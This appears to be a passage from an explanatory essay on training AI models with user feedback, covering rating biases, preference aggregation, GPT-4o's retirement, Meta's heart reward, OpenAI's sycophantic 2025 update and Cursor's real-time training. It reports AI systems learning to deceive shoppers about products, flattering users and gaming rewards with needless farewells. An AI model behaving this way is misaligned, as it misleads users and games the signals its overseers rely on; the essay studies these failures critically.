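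The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the potential involved false beliefs, value judgments or actions. The pattern also held across topics, so it can't be explained just by people giving more generous ratings when they talk about their relationships than when they write code.

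Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were again above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs.

The low ratings are unsurprising, because expressions of regret from users were one of the main signs of such harm. Some users wrote "It wasn't me" after sending a message that Claude had drafted. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative. People who have come to believe something false don't know it is false, and they may thank the assistant for showing them what they take to be the truth.

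These figures can't show what would have happened if Claude had answered differently. The same users might have given a more restrained answer just as many thumbs-up. *Who's in Charge?* also leaves open the possibility that many people do want to defer to an assistant.

The researchers also tested whether training would pass this preference on. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering answers, collected 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. The share of disempowering answers did not change much when the model picked from more replies, so it neither reproduced nor corrected the bias in the raw thumbs ratings.

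### Rating an answer after seeing the outcome

If users rate answers too early, a company could wait to collect ratings until users know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a faster substitute, which is to show raters a simulated outcome before they rate the answer.

Their main test was set in an online shop. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see every product's features. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $800 and the customer pays $1,000 for another one, the score is 0.8.

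A large language model played the customers. In the ordinary version of the training, it compared two conversations as soon as they ended and chose the one with better service. As training went on, satisfaction rose but the customers' scores fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to mislead people. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

In the hindsight version, the customer gives feedback only after deciding what to buy and after a simulator has worked out whether the product meets the requirement. Scores and satisfaction both rose during this training, and scores ended above zero. The results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses. Hindsight training on the shop alone also improved models' results on a general test of truthfulness, whereas ordinary training had worsened them. Liang and colleagues report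 that real people also made better purchases with the hindsight-trained chatbot and were more satisfied with it.

The method works because an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can influence those expectations. The simulator doesn't read the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is. This holds even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, as long as its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said.

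Outcomes are much harder to simulate outside shopping. A simulator can use a table of features to check whether a television has 8K resolution, but no table lists how employers will respond to a cover letter. If the simulator wrongly predicted that employers prefer boastful letters, the assistant would learn to write them.

Waiting for the real outcome avoids that error but creates others. The employer may take weeks to reply, by which time the developer may have replaced the version of the assistant that wrote the letter. The employer may also reject a good letter because another applicant had more experience. Many users won't answer a follow-up question, and the developer would have to learn more about their lives to ask a useful one. Letting people change old ratings, which ChatGPT users couldn't do in 2023, would be a simple first step and would at least capture the clearest cases of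 regret.

### Which preferences should count

Someone could accept all this evidence and still think that companies should give people what they choose. A person who wants sympathy after a quarrel may have good reasons. Withholding it for their own good is paternalism, and a company that knows little about their life is poorly placed to decide what is good for them. *Who's in Charge?* itself warns that an AI that replaces the user's value judgments with its own can disempower the user, "however well-intentioned". On this view, the film fan chose to stay up late, and regret the next morning doesn't prove that the choice was wrong.

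But the company helps produce the user choices it would defer to. It decides how each answer ends and how hard it is to resist asking for another. In Liang and colleagues' shopping example, a customer buys the wrong television because the chatbot misled them about it. A company that took this purchase as evidence of what the customer wanted would be measuring the effect of its own sales pitch.

Kleinberg and colleagues instead treat the preferences a person holds on reflection as their "actual" ones. This is less paternalistic than it may look, because the user remains the judge. A user who wishes the assistant had stopped at midnight, for example, wants help with their own goal. The company has to ask better questions rather than decide what a good life is.

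However, an assistant can influence what users endorse on reflection as well as what they choose on impulse. Most of the Claude users who acted on false beliefs continued to express those beliefs rather than regret. If the company had asked them to reflect, they would presumably have endorsed the conversations that misled them. Reflective preferences are a good guide only if people have accurate information when they reflect, and someone has to decide what counts as accurate.

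A more radical position treats every preference, considered or not, as fallible evidence of what is good for the person. The title of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues, suggests a similar view. A company could weigh ratings alongside whether users' beliefs are accurate, their work is good and their friendships are holding up, much as a doctor considers both a patient's wishes and the test results. This position most directly explains what is wrong with an assistant that confirms someone's delusion, even if that person stays satisfied.

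It also gives the company a lot of power. If users' objections are only evidence, the company can dismiss them as further signs of poor judgment. The company may also be wrong about what is good for users. Cheng and colleagues treat a greater willingness to apologise as a benefit, and in most quarrels it probably is. But someone whose partner is abusive may be right not to apologise, and an assistant trained to encourage reconciliation could seriously harm that person. An AI company may answer to nobody outside it, whereas doctors who override a patient's wishes have professional rules and answer to regulators.

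In practice, these positions often lead to the same recommendation. Someone who holds any of them can condemn the lie about the television, because nobody chose to be deceived. The recommendations differ when the user has accurate information and still picks an option they may regret. A company can settle some of those cases by asking people in advance. If a student says before sharing a story that they want blunt criticism, the assistant can keep giving it when the student later seeks praise. The company still has to choose a default for users who never state a preference.

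## Combining many users' reports into one signal

To choose a default, a company has to combine reports from users who want different things, and the method it uses can determine whose preferences prevail. If the reports are choices between pairs of answers, the usual first step is to turn them into scores.

### From choices to scores

The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a score, r. The chance that someone chooses answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

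P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from users' choices. If users choose A over B 60 percent of the time, the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If they also choose B over a third answer, C, 60 percent of the time, the gap between A and C is about 0.81. Users should then choose A over C 69 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

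A reward model uses a neural network to calculate the scores, and training adjusts the network so that these scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

Giving each answer a single score assumes that everyone shares one scale of quality. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. That is reasonable if the 40 percent who chose B misread the answers. But if they chose B because they need something different, A is the wrong answer for them, and collecting more choices won't change that.

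### Why choices hide intensity

Suppose two groups of users value the answers as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1, and everyone chooses the answer they value more.

| Group | Share of users | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Second | 40% | 0.1 | 0.9 | B |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.66 | |

A wins 60 to 40, although B is worth 65 percent more on average. Each member of the first group loses 0.1 by getting B instead of A, while each member of the second group loses 0.8 by getting A instead of B.

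The company sees only clicks, and a click looks the same whether the user's preference is slight or strong. If the first group valued A at 0.9 and B at 0.1, and the second valued A at 0.5 and B at 0.6, the vote would again be 60 to 40, but A would be far better on average (0.74 against 0.30). These averages also assume that 0.9 means the same benefit for everyone, and the company can't verify that from clicks, however many it collects.

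Inconsistent users reveal more. People are more likely to waver between answers they value almost equally, so suppose each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model in which the chance of choosing A is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(value of A − value of B))).

The number β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. As β rises, their choices give less information about how much they care. At β = 5, the first group chooses A 62 percent of the time and the second chooses B 98 percent of the time, so B wins overall by 62 to 38. At β = 20, the first group chooses A often enough that A wins by 53 to 47.

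Even when users waver in their choices, those choices don't in general reveal how much users value each answer on average, because two populations can make the same choices and have different averages. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when users always choose the answer they value more, no fixed procedure can always rank answers by their average value, even with unlimited choices.

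They give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on these customers' choices teaches the assistant to mention the grant less often. This saves the majority a few seconds of reading, but some poorer students may not find out how they could afford college. A representative sample would avoid selection bias but wouldn't prevent this if low-income students were still a minority.

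### Reward training as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that when users disagree, standard reward training ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the answers it could face.

When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen at random, and a model that can give any answer any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

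With only two answers, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, but with three it may not be. Suppose an assistant could give severe, balanced or flattering comments on a student's short story. If 55 percent of people prefer severe, then balanced, then flattering comments, and 45 percent prefer balanced, then flattering, then severe, the balanced comments win the Borda count even though a majority ranks the severe ones first.

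| Comments | Against severe | Against balanced | Against flattering | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Balanced | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Flattering | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The balanced comments win, although a majority prefers the severe ones. This is often a sensible compromise, but Halpern and colleagues note the objection that Borda favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

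Many developers reduce several people's judgments of a pair of answers to a single majority label before training, which can reverse the result. The top answer is then the one that wins the most head-to-head comparisons, which here is the severe answer.

Borda also gives too little weight to strong feelings. It counts only where each person ranks an answer, so a first choice counts the same whether that person needs it badly or barely prefers it. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that this can be a safeguard, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

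None of this matters much when people's valuations differ only by random variation that follows the same pattern for every answer, because the Borda order then matches the order of average value. Valuations may differ in roughly this way over small matters of wording, but they clearly don't in the Pell Grant example, where a few people gain a great deal from one particular answer.

Borda counts also depend on which other answers are in the comparison. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer answer A to answer B, and the company adds a clumsier paraphrase of B. Everyone prefers B to the paraphrase, but the 40 percent who prefer B to A also prefer the paraphrase to A. A's count remains 60 percent, while B's rises from 40 to 70 percent because B wins every comparison with its paraphrase. B now ranks first, although no user's preferences have changed. Adding a clumsier paraphrase of A instead would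 have increased A's lead.

Language models produce many paraphrases, so this could easily happen. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. But someone has to decide what counts as close, since two versions of a cover letter may have almost the same wording even though only one includes the hospital job.

### How much value an aggregation rule can lose

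Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the result can get. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value users could have had to the average value the method delivers. In the two-group example, choosing A instead of B loses a factor of 0.66/0.40, or 1.65.

They assume that every value lies between 0 and 1, that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model with the same β, and that the company has unlimited comparisons. If each user supplies only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no aggregation rule can guarantee a distortion below

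(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The Borda count's worst case can be no higher than the square of this number.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee any rule can give | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

A numerical version of their proof shows where the loss comes from. Let β be 5, and suppose 20 percent of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 80 percent value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The special answer then wins almost exactly half its comparisons, because the minority nearly always choose it and the majority, whose preference against it is slight, often choose it too. The other answers also tie with one another, so no rule can use the comparisons to find the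 special answer, even though it is worth 0.20 on average and the others only 0.08.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. This is useful when majorities go in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because the assistant can give each answer some of the time. But it doesn't reveal how strongly users prefer an answer, so it also selects A in the 60–40 example, where everyone reliably chooses the answer they value more.

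In practice, developers also keep the assistant close to the original model during training. Under that limit, the worst-case loss for standard reward training can grow exponentially with β. If the assistant can seldom give the best answer, it has to choose among other answers that users have rarely compared, and the scores for those answers may be badly wrong. The proof relies on comparisons between answers very different from those the model usually writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when the compared answers match what the model usually writes, as they roughly would if a company compared answers from its current assistant.

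The bounds also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks assistants by Bradley–Terry scores computed from people's choices between anonymous answers. The top-ranked assistant could be considerably less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

These are all worst cases, so they don't show how much value real assistants lose. Nobody knows β for actual users, who are probably more consistent about some requests than others.

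### Criteria from the study of voting

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, offers criteria for choosing between rules for combining reports. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use the theory to decide whose feedback to collect, what kind to ask for and how to combine it.

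Two of the best-known criteria are unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the group ranking must place it higher. Independence requires that the group's order of A and B depend only on how each person orders those two. Borda can violate this, as the example with the clumsy paraphrase of B showed. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, any rule that meets both criteria and produces a group ranking from every possible set of individual rankings must always follow one particular person's preferences. A company therefore can't avoid these problems just by finding a better formula for combining rankings.

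A pure Borda count satisfies unanimity, but Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that reward models can violate it. They studied models that score an answer by adding up its features with fixed weights. Because every answer is scored with the same weights, the weights that best fit all the comparisons can still get a unanimous pair wrong. For example, every user might prefer the cover letter with the hospital job, but if most other comparisons favour shorter letters, the model could learn to prefer the version without it.

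This proves that such failures are possible but not that they are common, and people rarely agree completely anyway. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Ge and colleagues restored the guarantee by adapting a rule from voting theory. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another training method, which went against unanimous and majority preferences less often than standard training did. It is still hard to run efficiently when there are many answers to rank.

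### Five ways to combine reports differently

Neither criterion determines how much weight a minority's strong preference should get. The table below shows the same two groups and adds an answer, C, that everyone values at 0.51.

| What the assistant gives | First group (60%) | Second group (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to everyone | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B to everyone | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
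| C to everyone | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| A to the first group, B to the second | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

**One vote per user.** Counting clicks gives frequent raters more influence. Suppose 100 heavy users each make 20 choices and pick A 80 percent of the time, while 900 others make one choice each and 40 percent of them pick A. A gets 68 percent of the clicks, but 44 percent of the vote if every user counts equally. Weighting users equally is easy to compute, but it requires a record of which choices came from the same person, and it gives less weight to people who may depend on the product most. It also doesn't change the result in the earlier example with two groups, because A already wins there with one vote per user.

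If the company scored answers separately for each group, it would at least see that the second group prefers B. But it would have to know which group each user belongs to, and small groups require a lot of data. Scoring a group with 1 percent of users as precisely as the whole population takes about 100 times as many comparisons in total. An easier first step is the reward model Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, which predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that users may disagree, and no one has to label the groups.

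**Protecting the worst-off group.** This rule scores each answer by its value to the group that values it least, then chooses the answer with the highest score. Between A and B it picks B, which seems right. But when C is also available it picks C, which raises the first group's value by 0.01 and lowers the average from 0.66 to 0.51. Someone also has to decide which groups count, including whether to protect a group that wants harmful answers.

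The rule also requires information about how strongly users feel, which single choices don't reveal. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of user and how common they are. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. But linking one person's choices reduces their privacy, and Anthropic limits this by removing user IDs from rated conversations.

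**Agreement across groups that usually differ.** The social network X applies this rule to Community Notes, the user-written corrections under posts. A note appears only if people who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. If an answer has to be worth at least 0.5 to each group, B and C pass and A fails. The rule makes it harder for one large group to decide the result alone. But it can reject an accurate answer that one side dislikes and accept a flattering one that both sides enjoy. It also does little for a minority that doesn't fit the main division, such as low-income students in a dispute between political parties.

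**Personalisation.** Giving each group its own favourite produces the highest average in the table, though most of the improvement over A comes from switching everyone to B. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method for doing this when groups overlap, in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. An assistant can't give a retired nurse one answer as a retiree and another as a nurse, and ten overlapping groups can form more than a thousand combinations. Their method learns a mix of answers for each group and gives each user a blend of their groups' mixes.

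Researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. It learned from one simulated choice per person, and the researchers used the ratings to measure how well it did. For the group that did worst, the best mix of coffees for that group was worth 1.08 times what the method delivered, compared with 1.28 times for Nash learning. Compared with serving coffees at random, training on the population as a whole raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups.

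Serving coffees at random scored 1.12 on the same measure, so personalisation was only slightly better for the worst-off group. The researchers also chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the data, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among an assistant's possible replies. In a second test, an AI model imitated people with different backgrounds and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. Picking an explanation at random did much worse in this test, at 1.74, because two of the explanations were wrong. Personalisation scored 1.07 and Nash learning 1.36.

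Personalisation requires the company to collect and use more information about people. It also makes flattery easier, because an assistant that learns what each user likes to hear can say it to them. It works only when the answer one person receives doesn't affect anyone else, which is roughly why OpenAI rejected tailored political content.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI already offered a simple form of personalisation through ChatGPT's model selector, which lets subscribers choose a model. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI twice removed a model that a small group of subscribers strongly preferred.

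*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o. Protests began within hours. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back less than 24 hours later, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026), but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

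OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It said it had since used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It reported that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day.

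The 0.1 percent figure may understate how often people chose GPT-4o when they could. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers could use the model selector. If the figure covers all ChatGPT users, most of the people counted couldn't have chosen GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of subscribers. OpenAI didn't publish the share among subscribers.

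A daily figure also misses occasional users. If each person who liked GPT-4o used it one day in five, a daily figure of 0.1 percent would mean that 0.5 percent of users depended on it to some extent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in Fortune that 0.1 percent of users still used the model every day, which is a different claim from OpenAI's. Even 0.1 percent is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

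The protests show what some of these people valued. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X from the nine days around the first removal. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many also objected to losing the choice of model, including one user who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

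Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. Of the 22,879 that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent its style or the quality of its answers, and 29 percent users' rights. Another 28 percent said that no replacement was as good, which contradicts OpenAI's view that its improvements were ready. (Posts could have two reasons.)

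These numbers can't show how many users felt this way. Everyone in both samples had used the campaign's hashtag. Wu's posts came from only 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each, and Lai's came from 381 accounts. Counting posts therefore gives extra weight to the campaigners who post most often, much as counting clicks gives extra weight to frequent raters. GovTech reports that more than 20,000 people signed a petition to bring GPT-4o back, but a signature doesn't show how much someone used the model or what they would give up to keep it.

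The dispute also differs from the choice between A and B because keeping GPT-4o in the selector didn't force anyone else to use it. The majority's preference for newer models was therefore not in itself a reason to remove it. The relevant drawback was the work of maintaining the model, and OpenAI argued that retiring it let the company concentrate on the models most people use. OpenAI didn't say how much work that was, so outsiders can't judge whether avoiding it outweighed the loss to the people who wanted GPT-4o.

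Strong attachment to GPT-4o doesn't prove that the model was good for its users, either. Users had also seemed to like its sycophantic April 2025 update. According to Wu, OpenAI had listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Reducing such reliance could be a good reason to retire a model, but the January announcement relied on usage and better replacements. That reason also doesn't address the complaint of people who used GPT-4o for creative work and found the new models worse at it.

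In May 2026, #Keep4o Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026) proposed that OpenAI sell access to GPT-4o as an extra with a daily limit if it wouldn't restore the model for all paying users. A price would help measure how strongly users preferred the model, because those who barely preferred it wouldn't pay much. But it would also favour wealthier users, and someone who relied on GPT-4o for emotional support might pay a great deal for something that was harming them.

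OpenAI also soon retired GPT-5.1, one of the two replacements that the feedback had shaped, on 11 March 2026 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). GPT-4o stayed available to developers, but the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in October that OpenAI would withdraw the oldest developer version on 23 October (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). By then, one campaigner was asking OpenAI to publish the finished model without its training data or methods. That would let people keep GPT-4o without OpenAI having to run it, but OpenAI could no longer correct or withdraw it.

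## Training and releasing models on user feedback

Once a company has turned users' reactions into a score, it can train the next version of its assistant to raise that score and use similar signals to decide whether to release that version. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have tried this on live products, and all three have reported problems.

### Meta's heart reactions

Meta's method, Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback, relies on the hearts that users leave by pressing and holding a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1 percent of messages get one, but Han and colleagues chose hearts because Meta has enough traffic to collect plenty of them, because a heart is clearly positive (even if it doesn't show what the user liked), and because people who leave hearts are more likely to come back.

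The link with retention was slightly stronger for hearts than for thumbs-up. When the share of first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8 percent higher, after adjusting for differences such as how many prompts each person sent. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5 percent higher odds.

These links are weak. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if half of users would otherwise return, 8 percent higher odds means 51.9 percent return. A difference of ten percentage points is also large when the average is one heart per thousand messages. And people who already like the chatbot may be the ones who leave hearts and come back, in which case training it to earn more hearts wouldn't bring anyone back.

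The researchers then trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. They used a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10 percent so the model had enough of them to learn from. On later conversations, it scored a reply with a heart higher than one without in about 85 percent of random pairs. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers left that problem to a separate safety reward.

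Before training an assistant on these scores, Meta checked whether they predicted live results. It had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average score with the change in hearts in its A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Before showing a version to users, Meta could therefore tell whether it would get fewer hearts.

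However, none of those ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts. Training on a score reinforces whatever raises it, including features that only happened to coincide with hearts in the past, so the score can stop being a good forecast once a developer starts training on it.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For all three, they gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward, learned from annotators' choices, and 0.3 to the safety reward. They varied only the weight of the heart reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

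| | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to about 1,100 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The margin of error for the smaller gain runs from under 1 percent to nearly 19 percent. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one person can send many prompts, so the true margin is wider. The smaller gain could therefore be due to chance, though the larger one almost certainly isn't.

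The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4 percent at the lower weight and 16 percent at the higher one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness reward was a Bradley–Terry model, in which only the gap between two scores matters. If its scores are still on that scale, the gap of 0.07 at the lower weight means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 52 percent of the time. The gap of 0.25 at the higher weight means they would prefer it about 56 percent of the time, which is a noticeable but not dramatic loss.

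The goodbyes arose because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model therefore gave farewells high scores, and training on those scores made the assistant say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving. One high-scoring reply to a greeting said that it had been nice chatting. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight repeatedly answered "Bye!" Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original.

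The users were probably rewarding the conversation as a whole, but the reward model could credit only the message that received the heart. The training set-up made this worse because each reward had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward couldn't penalize a needless goodbye that the heart reward was scoring.

The goodbyes explain very little of the 28 percent gain. They became more common by about two percentage points, and if each was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, they would add only about 2 percent to the total. Most of the gain probably came from the assistant's tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

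It is harder to tell whether the cheerfulness was also reward hacking, because people in a role-play may simply want a warmer character. User retention would be the best evidence, since it was a main reason for choosing hearts, but Han and colleagues report no retention figures for the three versions.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI added a similar reward, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, to a much more widely used product when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The update made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI later explained that the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

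Adding a reward weakens the others even if their weights stay the same. In Meta's experiment, helpfulness had 70 percent of the total weight without the heart reward, 64 percent when the heart reward had a weight of 0.1, and 54 percent when it had a weight of 0.3. OpenAI hasn't given its weights, but it described a similar effect when it explained that the update weakened the main reward.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as ones that may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" without giving better answers. By that description, sycophancy is a kind of reward hacking that exploits the fact that people like to hear they are right.

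Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on trials by experts and a small A/B test. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm caused by malicious users. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had built many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going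 and too lavish with praise.

The two accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI wrote that its expert testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. If the testers couldn't name the problem, OpenAI needed better tests, but if they did name it and managers overruled them, it needed to give the testers more power.

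Complaints began as soon as OpenAI released the update. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Two days after finishing the rollout, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. It then restored the previous version over about 24 hours.

That previous version, known as GG, was also too sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

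### What caused the sycophancy

OpenAI's account is clear about what the update contained and how the model behaved, but its explanation of the cause is only an early assessment. The company thinks the user feedback probably amplified the problem. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer account, in which OpenAI's teams examined how they had made HH and found that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. This finding fits the experiments in which people rated flattering assistants highly, as well as what happened at Meta, but the account is a brief summary of an internal investigation. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the thumbs reward and measure how much sycophancy remained. Neither account mentions such a test.

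The cause also affects what other companies should learn. If the thumbs reward was mainly responsible, a lower weight might have prevented the problem. If the problem arose only when several harmless-looking changes were combined, testing each change separately will miss such problems, however carefully the company sets each weight.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat issues such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its A/B tests. For some releases, it planned to let volunteers try the model earlier and give direct feedback.

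In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised more ways for users to test models and comment before release. This could help if the testers explained what bothered them, but collecting more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings wouldn't, since the users in the A/B test already seemed to like the model.

OpenAI has continued to respond to feedback about warmth, partly through settings. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that users can choose a style such as "friendly" in addition to using the controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A setting has an advantage over a reward because users ask for warmth openly, so the company doesn't have to infer it from clicks. It also doesn't change the assistant for other users.

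Warmth can be harmful even when users choose it. According to a report in the Greek newspaper To Vima, GPT-4o's popularity and its potential for harm seem to come from the same quality, a tendency to build emotional bonds by mirroring and encouraging people. Someone who picks the friendliest setting may be getting the potential for harm along with the appeal.

Commercial pressure has also persisted. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

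OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Futurism takes this to mean that OpenAI would rely more on feedback and risk more sycophancy. Altman could also have meant filtering feedback better or measuring satisfaction over a longer period, so the quote doesn't show that OpenAI returned to the training method it used in April.

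### A new coding model every five hours

Meta's experiment and OpenAI's update each involved a separate round of training followed by a test on users. Cursor has shortened the cycle to about five hours for Composer, the model that writes and edits code in its editor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how it works:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version.
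2. It turns what those users do into rewards. The signals it tracks include whether the model's edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply.
3. It adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. It runs the new version through automated tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant declines.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users and starts again.

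Cursor usually trains its models in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that learning from real users removes the need to simulate that person. Cursor also trains and releases new versions quickly so that the model learns mostly from reactions to its own recent behaviour. Reactions to an older version would be a less reliable guide, and would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

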